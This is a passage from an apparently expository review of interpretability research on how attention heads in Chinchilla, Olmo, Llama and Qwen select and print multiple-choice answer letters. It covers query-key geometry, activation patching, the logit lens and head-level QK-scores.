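Knowing that L40H62 attends to the right label doesn't explain how its query and keys match. To study this, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries from the final token and keys from the four labels over 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into an average, which is the same for all prompts and labels, and a remainder:

$$q = q_\mu + q_\delta, \qquad k = k_\mu + k_\delta$$

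Multiplying out the attention score (before scaling) and grouping everything that involves the average key gives three products:

$$q \cdot k = q \cdot k_\mu + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta + q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$$

The product $q \cdot k_\mu$ is the same for all four labels in a prompt, so it can't favour any one of them. The product $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$ could favour the correct label if the keys encoded whether their labels were correct, because the head could then use the same query on every prompt. The product $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ can favour it only if the query carries information about the particular answer. In all the correct letter heads, only $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ identified the correct label.

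This result counts against the route in which the labels themselves record whether the right content has already appeared. If the correct letter heads worked that way, $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$ would contain information about the answer. The team thought L30H45, which they didn't class as a correct letter head, might use a version of this route.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the options, and broke the residual stream down into features, directions that seem to stand for particular concepts. The heads attended to 1945 largely because the vectors there contained a "correct answer" feature, which matched a part of the query that is always present. Another match strengthened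 the attention when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To check this, they weakened the feature on the correct option and added it to a wrong one.

The two results needn't conflict, because the heads attend to different tokens. Those in Haiku attend to tokens from the option's content onwards, whose vectors can already reflect whether the content is right, while the correct letter heads in Chinchilla attend to the labels before the content. Chinchilla's content gatherers might work like the heads in Haiku, but Lieberum and colleagues didn't split the gatherers' attention scores in the same way.

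### Three dimensions and a tetrahedron

To find out how many directions the correct letter heads need, the team used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65 to 80 per cent of the variance for the queries and keys together, and 80 to 90 per cent for the values. This is a large reduction, since the heads' OV matrices have rank 128.

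The heads worked as well with queries, keys and values reduced to three dimensions as with the full vectors. Their direct effects hardly changed. In a second test, the team calculated attention patterns from the reduced queries and keys and patched them in at the final token. This changed Chinchilla's answers as much as patching in attention from the full vectors did.

In these three dimensions, the keys of L40H62 form four tight clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the matching corners but are more spread out. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that the keys stay the same whichever answer is correct, and that the spread of the queries reflects the model's uncertainty.

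A simple version of this shape puts the keys at these points:

$$A = (1,1,1), \quad B = (1,-1,-1), \quad C = (-1,1,-1), \quad D = (-1,-1,1)$$

A query at the same point as C has a dot product of 3 with C's key and −1 with each of the other keys. Softmax turns these scores into an attention weight of 0.95 on C. Chinchilla's geometry is less regular, since the average queries and keys of at least two letters overlapped substantially in every correct letter head.

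The number of dimensions is less remarkable than it looks, because any four points fit in three dimensions. Let $c_A$, $c_B$, $c_C$ and $c_D$ be the average keys for the four letters after subtracting the overall average. They add up to zero, so

$$c_D = -(c_A + c_B + c_C)$$

All four therefore lie in the space spanned by the first three, which has at most three dimensions. Stanford's *Discriminant analysis*, a page on statistical classification, notes that the averages of $K$ classes always fit in a space of at most $K-1$ dimensions, so ten options would need at most nine. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

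Even a nearly regular tetrahedron would be weak evidence of special structure. Four random directions in a 128-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another, so points at equal distances along them are all about equally far apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a related criticism of research that treated similar shapes as a discovery about how models represent categories such as animals. It reports that the shapes appear even when random numbers replace the model's trained unembedding matrix.

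The individual keys stay close to their four averages, and the queries point towards the correct corners. The argument about dimensions guarantees neither, so both findings are evidence about how the heads work. The keys could have varied greatly with the subject and wording of the question, and three dimensions would then have lost much of what distinguishes them. The success of the reduced attention mostly confirms the finding about keys, because if the keys lie close to four points in a three-dimensional space, any part of a query perpendicular to that space has almost no effect on which label gets the most attention.

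### Changing the labels

The geometry shows that the heads distinguish the four options, but not whether they do so by position or by label, because the second option is always labelled B when the labels are in their usual order. The team first guessed that the queries and keys encode an item's place in a list, which they called the "Nth item in a list" feature. If so, the three-dimensional space they had found with A, B, C and D should also work with other labels.

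They repeated the attention test with altered prompts, still using the space from the original labels:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons in place of line breaks | Little change |
| Opening line about a knowledgeable AI removed | Little change |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | Chinchilla did the task poorly; correct letter heads seemed not to contribute |

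The result with random letters supports the view that the feature depends on both an answer's place in the list and the usual letters. A feature that encoded only place should have worked about as well with O, E, B and P as with A, B, C and D, while one tied only to the usual letters should have recovered almost nothing.

The vectors fit this account. With the other labels, the keys of L40H62 pointed in nearly the same directions as before and the queries in roughly the same directions, but both were shorter, especially with numbers. In the toy tetrahedron, halving the lengths of the query and the keys divides every dot product by four. The scores become 0.75 for the correct label, C, and −0.25 for the others. C still gets the most attention, but its weight falls from 0.95 to 0.48.

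Lieberum and colleagues offered two explanations. The keys and queries might partly encode the particular letter, or the place-in-a-list feature might be weaker for lists that were rare in the training data. Both explanations predict the same result, so these tests can't distinguish them. The query probably doesn't just match a fixed position in the prompt, because patching attention still worked between prompts of different lengths, where the same label stands at different positions.

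The failure with numbers is harder to interpret. Chinchilla did badly on these prompts even without any intervention, so there was little success for the heads to explain. Besides changing the labels, the team also had to remove the brackets, rewrite the end of the prompt, and count several forms of each answer, such as "1" and "one". They reported from informal checks that the values at the numbers seemed intact but that the heads barely attended to the numbers, which suggests that the QK circuit failed rather than the OV circuit.

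Unlike the query and key spaces, the three-dimensional value space from A, B, C and D worked badly with other labels. This makes sense because the values encode which letter to print, and a space that distinguishes only those four letters can't represent O or P.

### The algorithm as pseudocode

Lieberum and colleagues summed up a correct letter head as a short computer program:

1. Read the keys to get the item number of each label.
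2. Read the query at the final token to get the number of the correct item.
3. Find the position whose item number best matches the query.
4. Read the value at that position to get the letter.
5. Increase the logit of that letter.

This is ordinary attention with meaningful names for the keys, query and values. The names are only approximate. "Item number" implies that the labels could be anything, which the tests with random letters and numbers contradict. The program also picks a single best match, while a real head spreads its attention, so it leaves out the weaker attention that L40H62 would give to unfamiliar labels. The team doubted that the program could predict how the head would treat a mix of labels such as 1, 2, C and D. They concluded that a program like this is useful for a rough account of the whole circuit, but more detailed predictions still need the underlying linear algebra.

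They found that largely the same heads were involved in answering the questions about random tokens, so the mechanism isn't confined to MMLU. They didn't examine what these heads do in ordinary text, where the heads may have other functions.

In the Alignment Forum summary, co-author Neel Nanda called the match with an item's place in a list "pretty messy" and guessed that such features are messy in models of every size. He added that the methods worked at Chinchilla's scale but took many months of manual effort, which made him somewhat more optimistic about studying small models. It was still unknown whether other models use the same algorithm as Chinchilla.

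## Llama, Olmo and Qwen: the layers where the answer letter is settled

Lieberum and colleagues studied a closed model, mostly on one set of exam questions. In 2024, Wiegreffe and colleagues posted a study of models that anyone can download, and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They asked which layers determine the letter a model prints, and whether the same layers matter on easy questions, hard questions and questions with unusual labels.

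### Three models and three kinds of question

The team tested ten models and kept the best performer from each of three families: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Llama and Olmo have the same number of layers and heads, while Qwen is smaller, with 28 layers of 12 heads each.

A model can score well by favouring one letter if that letter is often correct. To rule this out, the team put each question in 12 forms, combining four positions for the correct answer with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4). In most experiments, they put three solved examples with the same labels before the question.

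Two of the question sets, MMLU and HellaSwag, were established benchmarks. HellaSwag is a commonsense test in which the model picks the best way to complete a short passage. The third was the set of colour questions that includes the corn example, which isolates symbol binding. The team wrote 108 of these questions, used three as the solved examples and tested the models on the other 105. They drew the wrong options at random from the ten colours in the set.

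With the usual labels, Olmo got 100 per cent of the colour questions right, 62.4 per cent of HellaSwag and 53.5 per cent of MMLU. The team could therefore check whether the same layers mattered for tasks that were easy and hard for the model.

### Moving the correct answer from A to B

To locate the choice, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two versions of the same question that differed only in the order of the options:

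| Label | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | yellow | grey |
| B | grey | yellow |
| C | blue | blue |
| D | pink | pink |
| Model's answer | A | B |

They patched the second prompt's residual stream at the final token into the first prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the scores of the four letters. They used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly.

This patch replaces the final token's entire vector at that layer, not just the output of one head. Once the copied vector contains the choice of B, patching at any later layer should also produce B. At the last layer, the patch must produce B because the model computes the answer from that vector alone. The informative result is therefore the earliest layer at which the patch changes the answer.

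In Olmo, the answer letter was settled at layer 24. On the colour questions, patching layer 24 changed the answer from A to B, while patching an earlier layer left it at A. Later layers didn't reverse the change, and slightly lowered the other letters' scores. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, though layers 22 and 23 had a small effect there. The pattern was much the same regardless of which positions the team swapped or which direction they patched in.

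The team then patched each layer's attention and MLP outputs separately and found that attention was responsible. Next, they patched single heads in the last ten layers, 320 of Olmo's 1,024 heads, on part of HellaSwag. One head accounted for the effect in layer 24. The paper identifies this head, and the key layers of Llama and Qwen, only in plots. Across all three models, Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the choice to the attention heads of one to three middle layers.

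The first version of the study had used older models and questions with two options. It gives a rough idea of how much the key layers vary:

| Model | Key layers | Layers in the model | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 15 to 21 | 40 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Olmo 7B SFT | 21 | 32 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 0724 7B Instruct | 24 | 32 | 0.75 |

Layer 24 is only loosely a "middle" layer. Numbering starts at 0, so it is the 25th of 32 layers and closer to the end of the network than to the centre, though it comes before the layers that do most to raise the letter's score. The key layers also changed with the number of solved examples in the prompt, so they aren't a fixed property of a model.

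Information about the correct option's place or letter reaches the final token at layer 24. Olmo may have selected the content, "yellow", several layers earlier, but this experiment would not detect that because "yellow" is correct in both prompts. Suppose that by layer 20 the final token already encodes "yellow" but not its place in the list. Copying that vector from the second prompt to the first would change nothing, because later heads would still find "yellow" beside A.

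### Why the letter becomes visible later

The team's second method, vocabulary projection, requires no intervention. It applies the model's output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(r_T^{(\ell)}\big)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's last normalisation step. Researchers also call this method the logit lens. Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted the scores of the four letters after each layer, along with the highest score of any other token, to see when the letters outscored every other token.

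In Olmo, the letter the model went on to output gained most at layers 26 and 29, after the layer identified by patching. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens, which is one reason the team reported probabilities as well as logits. The layers were largely the same on all three question sets, and the team found similar results in Llama and Qwen.

The two methods can disagree because a vector may contain the choice in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't translate into a letter. In a toy model, suppose that layer 24 writes a direction meaning "second option", and that this direction has no effect on any letter's logit. Layer 26 reads it and adds 3 to the logit of B, and layer 29 adds another 4. The two methods would then give these results:

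| Layer | B's lead over A by projection, when B is correct | Answer after patching into the prompt where A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0 | A |
| 24 | 0 | B |
| 26 | 3 | B |
| 29 | 7 | B |

Patching detects the choice at layer 24 because layers 26 and 29 still run after the patch and convert the direction into a letter. Projection skips those layers, so it detects nothing until layer 26. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo similarly takes a couple of layers to turn the encoded choice into a higher score for the letter. They also warn that a low projected score in an early layer is uninformative, since the choice may already be there in another form.

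### Heads that raise particular letters

Only a few heads do this later work, about one to four in each of the layers involved. The first version of the study describes them in most detail, for Olmo 7B SFT on HellaSwag questions with two options. The team projected the output of each head and MLP onto the vocabulary separately, and found 13 components that clearly favoured one of the two letters:

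| Components | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 3 | Favour A whichever letter the model prints, but less strongly when it prints B |
| 4 | Favour B whichever letter the model prints, but less strongly when it prints A |
| 3 | Favour whichever letter the model prints |
| 3 | Active only when the model prints B, and weak even then |

The components in the third row resemble Chinchilla's correct letter heads only in what they write, because Lieberum and colleagues sorted those heads by where they attend.

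The components in the first two rows can still help the model choose, because their strength varies with the answer. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit of A when A is correct and 0.5 when B is correct, and another head adds 2 to the logit of B when B is correct and 0.5 when A is correct. The correct letter then leads by 1.5 in both cases. Each head always raises the same letter, but their combined effect favours the correct one. Chinchilla's single-letter heads may also contribute this way.

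All 13 components were also among those that raised the combined probability of A and B, so this model had no separate group that only chose between the two letters.

Attention heads outnumbered MLPs among the components that mattered, although each layer's MLP has about twice as many parameters as its attention heads. The team pointed out that heads are better suited to copying a label from the options because they can use information from the rest of the prompt.

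These roles come from projection, so they describe what each component writes, not what the model would do without it. Later research on a different task suggests that what a head writes is a good guide to its importance. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 on questions that required finding information in a long text and answering without simply copying it. It ranked heads by how strongly their output pointed towards the answer token. Replacing the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages ruined performance, and this took fewer heads than when they were ranked by attention. Nobody has yet run the same test on the heads that favour particular letters in the older Olmo.

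### Unfamiliar labels

Most of the ten models could answer the colour questions with all three sets of labels, including the numbers 1 to 4, on which Chinchilla did poorly. Part of the difference may be that their prompts included solved examples, which showed them how to answer with numbers, while Chinchilla's prompts had no solved examples.

When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D in their later layers before switching to the correct label, at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not report this switch for Llama. The solved examples in the prompt had already used the new labels three times, so the high scores for A to D probably reflect how common those letters are in training data.

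The switch may occur because the model first encodes the choice in a form close to the usual letters and then replaces it with the label in the prompt. If the second option is correct, B would lead at first and Z, that option's label in the prompt, would overtake it. But if all four usual letters rise about equally, the early scores show only that the model predicts a lettered list. The choice would then first become visible at the switch, even if the model had encoded it earlier in another form.

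Patching between prompts with different labels, as in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, can help show whether a vector carries the option's place in the list or the letter itself.

In the first version of the study, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the older Olmo, labeling the two options C and D. Attention at layer 21 had been decisive with A and B, but attention at layer 29 was decisive with C and D. A late step that fetches the label from the prompt would explain this. They present their account of the switch as a hypothesis, and they did not trace which positions the late heads read.

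The team also tried the labels O, E, B and P, which Lieberum and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. B marks the third option in that set but the second in an ordinary list, so a high early score for B could refer to either option. Q, Z, R and X avoid this ambiguity because none of them is a usual label.

### What averages over correct answers leave out

The patching experiments used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. Olmo got 62.4 per cent of the HellaSwag questions right, so this restriction excludes at least 37 per cent of its HellaSwag pairs. As in the Chinchilla and persuasion studies, the remaining pairs show little about how the model selects a wrong answer.

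Results from the first version show which pairs this removes. Olmo 7B SFT answered 76 per cent of its HellaSwag pairs correctly in both orders and 9 per cent wrongly in both. In the other 15 per cent, it printed the same letter in both orders, so it was right once and wrong once. Those pairs would be the most useful for learning whether the head that normally supplies the choice fails or later heads that favour one letter override it.

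Wiegreffe and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to wrong answers in the first version. The scores followed the letter that the model was about to print, whether or not it was correct. The later layers therefore seem to strengthen whatever the model has selected, and their outputs give no obvious sign of an error. The team did not patch wrong answers, so it is unclear whether errors arise at the same key layer.

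Averaging can also hide differences among the correct answers. For example, patching layers 22 and 23 might have a small average effect on HellaSwag because it shifts the logits slightly on every question, or because it changes the answer completely on a few questions and does nothing on the rest. In the second case, Olmo would settle the letter at layer 24 on most questions but earlier on a few.

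### How Olmo learned the format

The Allen Institute releases copies of Olmo from different stages of training, which allowed the team to watch the skill develop. They tested the base model, before any training to follow instructions, on the colour questions:

| Training steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 200,000 | 81% |
| About 652,000 (end of training) | 100% |

The drop to 81 per cent shows that the skill was not yet stable after the early jump. The gap in logits between the correct letter and the others also kept growing after the model had learned to choose among them.

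The first version of the paper looked more closely at a failing copy of an earlier Olmo 7B (version 1.7), taken after 350 billion tokens of training. This copy printed B on 99.5 per cent of the two-option colour questions. Like the smaller Chinchilla models, it had learned to give high probability to the answer letters but not which letter to choose. It failed to separate A from B especially from layer 29 onwards, where the successful copies did so clearly. By 1 trillion tokens, the same model answered almost all of the colour questions correctly.

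Its preference for B depended on the kind of question, however. On HellaSwag it mostly printed A, and it was right 85 per cent of the time when A was correct but only 20 per cent when B was.

If a model binds symbols perfectly on the colour questions but does badly on HellaSwag, Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of HellaSwag. The colour questions can't establish this for the finished Olmo 1.7 base model. It got 99 per cent of them right whether the answer was A or B. On HellaSwag, it was right every time when A was correct but only 6 per cent of the time when B was correct, so it printed A for almost every question. It may have been unable to judge most of the continuations and printed A by default, or it may have recognised some of the right ones and failed to print their letter.

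## Reading the model's choice from a single head

To test whether a model identified the correct answer but failed to print it, researchers can ignore the printed letter and score the options inside the network. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) did this with one attention head at a time in *Listening to the Wise Few*. They report that the best head in a model is often more accurate than the model's own output.

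### Scoring the options

The QK-score of option $i$ is the dot product of a head's query at the final token with its key at one token, $t_i$, which represents the option. The attention score is the attention weight on the same token:

$$S_{QK}(i) = q_T^\top k_{t_i}, \qquad S_{Att}(i) = \alpha_{T,t_i}$$

With either measure, the head's answer is the option with the highest score.

The team usually took $t_i$ to be the line break after the option's content, where the vector can reflect the whole option. The full stop before the line break also worked well, but averaging the score over all the content tokens worked poorly. The label was almost useless when the prompt had no solved examples, although some heads did well with it when the prompt had five. The team suggests there may be several types of these heads.

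The two measures can disagree because of how modern models encode position. Before comparing queries and keys, the models rotate each vector by an angle that depends on its position in the text (rotary position embedding, or RoPE), so the match depends partly on how far apart the two tokens are. The QK-score uses the vectors before this rotation.

Suppose that a head has two-dimensional vectors and that each token of distance turns a key by 6 degrees relative to the query. On the corn question, let the query be (2, 0) and the four keys (0.2, 0), (0.5, 0), (1.5, 0) and (1, 0):

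| Option | Distance from final token | QK-score | Score after rotation | Share of the four options' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. grey | 20 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| B. pink | 15 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| C. yellow | 10 | 3.0 | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| D. blue | 5 | 2.0 | 1.73 | 0.47 |

The last column omits the usual scaling of attention scores. The QK-score is highest for C, but the head actually attends most to D because D is closer.

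The two measures gave similar results. On Llama 3.1 8B without solved examples, their accuracies were within one percentage point on three of four question sets, and the QK-score was about four points better on HellaSwag. On Llama 2 7B, the attention score did slightly better on two sets. These results give little support to the team's claim that removing the rotation is critical.

### How the team chose its heads

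Tulchinskii and colleagues looked for what they call select-and-copy heads. Such a head selects an option by matching its query and keys, then copies that option's representation to the final token. Like Chinchilla's content gatherers, these heads read from the end of an option's content.

The team used 10,000 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, HellaSwag, CosmosQA (reading comprehension) and HaluDialogue (choosing a suitable reply in a conversation). To every question it added two options that were never correct, "I don't know" and "None of the above". These help to expose heads that ignore the question. For example, a head that always picks the last option would be right a quarter of the time with the original four options, but never with all six.

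To choose a head, the team measured every head's accuracy on 5 per cent of the questions and kept the most accurate one. The team then tested that head on the other 95 per cent. The standard method therefore needs labelled data (questions with known answers).

The team also tried two ways of choosing heads without using answers from the target question set. One ranks heads on a simple synthetic task and averages the scores of the top 5 per cent. The other, called HeadScore, uses only attention weights on unlabelled questions. It multiplies the average attention a head gives to the option tokens by the share of questions on which the head selects an option other than the one it selects most often. A head that gives these tokens 60 per cent of its attention and selects its most frequent option on 30 per cent of questions scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a head that always selects the same option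 scores zero.

In the three models where the team plots these rankings against accuracy, the head with the highest HeadScore on real questions was also consistently accurate. But some other high-scoring heads performed badly, so HeadScore is better for finding candidate select-and-copy heads than for identifying them by itself.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) uses a similar approach for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. It ranks heads by how sharply their attention falls on one option label, then keeps the four that stay in the top ten across all the label sets tested. The method works without knowing the correct answers, but sharp attention to a label doesn't show that the label is right.

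### Accuracy against the printed answer

The current version of the study by Tulchinskii and colleagues covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. The results for the Llama 3.1 8B base model show the main pattern. PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, uses a small sample to estimate a model's general preference for each letter, without using correct answers. It then removes that preference from the output probabilities.

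| Question set | Output | Output with PriDe | Best head | Output, five solved examples | Best head, five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 63.7% | 62.0% |
| CosmosQA | 80.6% | 84.7% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| HellaSwag | 38.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% |

Without solved examples, the head beats the ordinary output on all four sets, and by almost 25 points on HellaSwag. Five solved examples remove most of that advantage, except on HaluDialogue.

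The largest gain in the study was on HaluDialogue with the Llama 3.1 70B base model, where the model's output scored 18.9 per cent and its best head scored 68.7 per cent. Random guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so the model probably often chose one of the two that were never correct. The gain is as much evidence that the model handled the format badly as it is evidence of an unusually good head.

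Some gains remained after instruction tuning. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the best head scored 79.4 per cent on MMLU, against 73.8 for the model's output. But on Llama 3 70B, the output was slightly better than the best head on both MMLU and HellaSwag. The smallest Qwen model's output also beat its best head in several tests without solved examples.

The team also counted how often each method chose the correct content both before and after a random shuffle of the options. The head usually did better by this measure too. But the team repeated the search for the best head after the shuffle, so the two correct answers could come from different heads. The measure therefore tests how stable the whole procedure is, and may overstate how stable any one head is.

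### A task that requires no knowledge

In the synthetic task, the model must choose the option that corresponds to a given word. One option repeats the word, and the other three are random words. Like the random-token questions for Chinchilla, the task tests whether the model can handle the format without requiring factual knowledge.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 20 best heads got at least 99.5 per cent of the English questions right. Many also did well in Italian, French and Russian, and several stayed accurate as the number of options increased. In Llama 2 7B, seven of the ten best heads were the same in all four languages.

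These results show that the same heads can match content across many versions of the task, but not that they match by meaning alone. The study's abstract describes the task as having "zero surface overlap", yet the correct option in the printed examples repeats the word in the question, so a head that only matched repeated words could solve them.

The abstract also says that the label symbols don't affect the heads. This holds better for newer models. The four best heads of Llama 2 7B became less accurate when other labels replaced the usual letters, while the accuracy of Llama 3 8B's four best heads was much steadier.

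Heads chosen on the synthetic task scored 61.7 per cent on MMLU without solved examples, close to the 63.4 per cent for the head chosen on MMLU itself. On HellaSwag they scored only 49.1 per cent, compared with 63.4. The best heads for repeated words are therefore good at choosing short factual answers but worse at judging how a passage should continue.

### Do later layers spoil a better answer?

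The most accurate heads are mainly in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steadiest are in layers 12 to 21 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.38 to 0.66. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they are in layers 16 to 22 of 28, or about 0.57 to 0.79. Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that these layers hold correct answers that later layers tend to override.

The separate test questions largely rule out luck as the reason one head out of 1,024 performs well, because a head that was merely lucky on the first 500 questions would do worse on the next 9,500. Choosing one head from 1,024 also supplies only ten bits of information ($\log_2 1024 = 10$), far too little to encode thousands of answers, so the head must already carry information about which option is correct.

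That doesn't mean the model as a whole has the answer and then loses it, because the researchers used correct answers to find the useful head, while the model has to combine all its heads without that help. Heads also differ in which letters they are biased towards, and the selection tends to pick one whose bias does little harm on that question set. Heads chosen on the synthetic task did much worse on HellaSwag, which shows how much the choice of data can matter.

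The PriDe results are stronger evidence against the idea that later layers destroy the answer. PriDe changes only the final probabilities, by a fixed amount for each letter. This raises Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag from 38.8 to 63.0 per cent, so most of the information about the correct option must have survived to the last layer, masked by the model's preference for certain letters, which some heads may help to produce.

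This explanation doesn't fit every model. On Llama 2 7B without solved examples, PriDe lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 26.5 to 17.8 per cent, while the best head scored 33.0. PriDe's score is worse than guessing among the four real options, so it probably pushed the output towards the two extra ones. This result doesn't show whether a better correction would have recovered the answers.

Further training on the task gives some support to both sides. After the team trained Llama 2 7B on HaluDialogue, its output score without solved examples rose from 21.1 to 92.3 per cent, slightly above the best head's 90.5. The output can therefore catch up once a model has learned the format. But with one solved example in the prompt, the trained model's output score fell to 47.4 per cent, while the best head still scored 85.8. In this case, the correct answer could often be read from the head even when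 the model's output was wrong.

To look for overridden answers directly, the team compared the best head with the output on each question. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

| Question set | Only the head correct | Only the output correct | Head's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 8.0% | 6.1% | 1.9 points |
| CosmosQA | 8.6% | 2.6% | 6.0 points |
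| HellaSwag | 5.9% | 5.3% | 0.7 points |
| HaluDialogue | 15.1% | 6.4% | 8.6 points |

The first column is consistent with later layers losing a correct answer, and the second with later layers correcting a wrong one. But any two imperfect methods would disagree on some questions, so the net gain is more informative than either column. On HellaSwag, the net gain was too small to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

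The team then counted how many heads in each layer of the same model selected each option. In the first layer, all 28 heads selected A. Near the middle, up to 25 of 28 selected F. The team interprets this as a sign of uncertainty because they describe F as "I don't know". But F is the last option, and in the printed examples it is "None of the above". A preference for the last option would also explain the result.

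When the model answered correctly, the right option became the most common choice among the heads at a relative depth of about 0.68, and 22 of 28 heads selected it at 0.82. When the model answered wrongly, no option was selected by much more than half the heads in the later layers. If later layers usually overrode a correct answer, the heads should first converge on the right option and then switch to another. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge that the results look more like "a failure to consolidate".

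The method also selects heads by how often they are right, not by whether they determine the model's answer. A head that controls the printed letter should point to the wrong option whenever the model makes a mistake, and ranking heads by accuracy penalises this. The QK-score is therefore good for finding correct answers inside the network but less suited to explaining errors. To find heads that determine the printed letter, one would rank them by agreement with the output and then intervene on them.

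### Removing the heads

To test whether the heads affect the output, the team set the outputs of all heads with above-chance QK-scores to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell almost to chance. As a control, the team removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and repeated this five times.

This is good evidence that the base model depends on something in that group of heads. It doesn't show that the single most accurate head is essential, because the team zeroed the whole group at once. Some of the damage may come from the zeroing itself. The result also doesn't show whether the heads are used for multiple choice in particular or for language tasks in general.

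The effect was less specific to the selected heads in two other models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek-trained Qwen. Removing those heads still did substantial damage, but removing random heads sometimes did about as much. The team suggests that these models may also rely on other heads to choose an answer.

### From listed options to chains of reasoning

In *Think, Align, Select*, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues applied the same score to questions that require more reasoning. They first used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and compared immediate answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. For answers after reasoning, they took the query from the token just before the final answer letter. They again used labelled questions to choose one head.

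| Model | Output, immediate | Best head, immediate | Output, after reasoning | Best head, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 33.4% | 36.8% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.6% | 49.3% | 35.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.2% | 44.4% | 37.7% | 37.2% |

When the two Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, the head lost its advantage. These models normally reason first, which may partly explain their low scores when they answered immediately. Reading the head gave a good answer without that reasoning, which could run to 3,000 tokens, so in some cases it may be a substitute that takes less compute. For Llama and the larger DeepSeek model, the head still had an advantage after the models reasoned.

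Obozov and colleagues also used the score to choose among complete solutions. Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the problems with both right and wrong solutions. They compared the query at the end of each solution with the key at the end of the problem, then chose the solution with the highest score.

On 259 problems from the mathematics set MATH-500, the best head selected a correct solution 53.8 per cent of the time, against 32.0 per cent for a baseline that relies on agreement among the solutions. A head chosen on a variant of Humanity's Last Exam scored 40.2 per cent on MATH-500, and a head chosen on MATH-500 did no better than the baseline on that variant (31.6 against 31.8 per cent). A head's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the questions used to choose it. The task has no list of options, so these results don't show that the same select-and-copy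 mechanism is at work.

### Scoring what a head writes

The QK-score measures where a head would attend before the model applies positional encoding. It doesn't include the OV circuit, so showing that "select-and-copy" heads also copy requires separate evidence.

Logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), the method in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, covers both circuits. For a source position $j$ and a correct answer token $y$, it calculates

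$$\phi_{T,j} = \alpha_{T,j}\; u_y^\top W_O v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector at $j$ and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for $y$. This is direct logit attribution, split up by the position from which the head reads. The method adds up the contributions from the passage that contains the answer and subtracts the contribution expected from an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text.

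In the study's example, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki". The first gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". The second gives it a weight of 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that logit. Ranking by attention would choose the first head, while LOCOS chooses the second.

To test how much the OV circuit matters, the study compared LOCOS with a version that used only attention but was otherwise identical. Disabling the top 50 heads from LOCOS reduced Qwen3 8B's score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.40 to zero, while disabling the top 50 from the attention-only version reduced it to 0.15. Looking at what heads write makes the ranking more reliable across models, although on Gemma-3 27B, disabling the heads from the attention-only version did more damage.

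A second control tested whether the method merely finds heads that raise the answer's logit. Some heads raise it mainly by using information from outside the relevant passage. Disabling these heads left performance close to normal.

The LOCOS study tested retrieval from long texts instead of multiple choice, so it has not yet settled what select-and-copy heads write. On multiple choice, the LOCOS formula would also give a score near zero to any middle-layer head that writes its choice in a form that only later layers turn into a letter, as seems to happen in Olmo. In the retrieval task, only two of the top ten heads by LOCOS in Qwen3 8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3 12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching.

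## How persuasive text redirects the selecting heads

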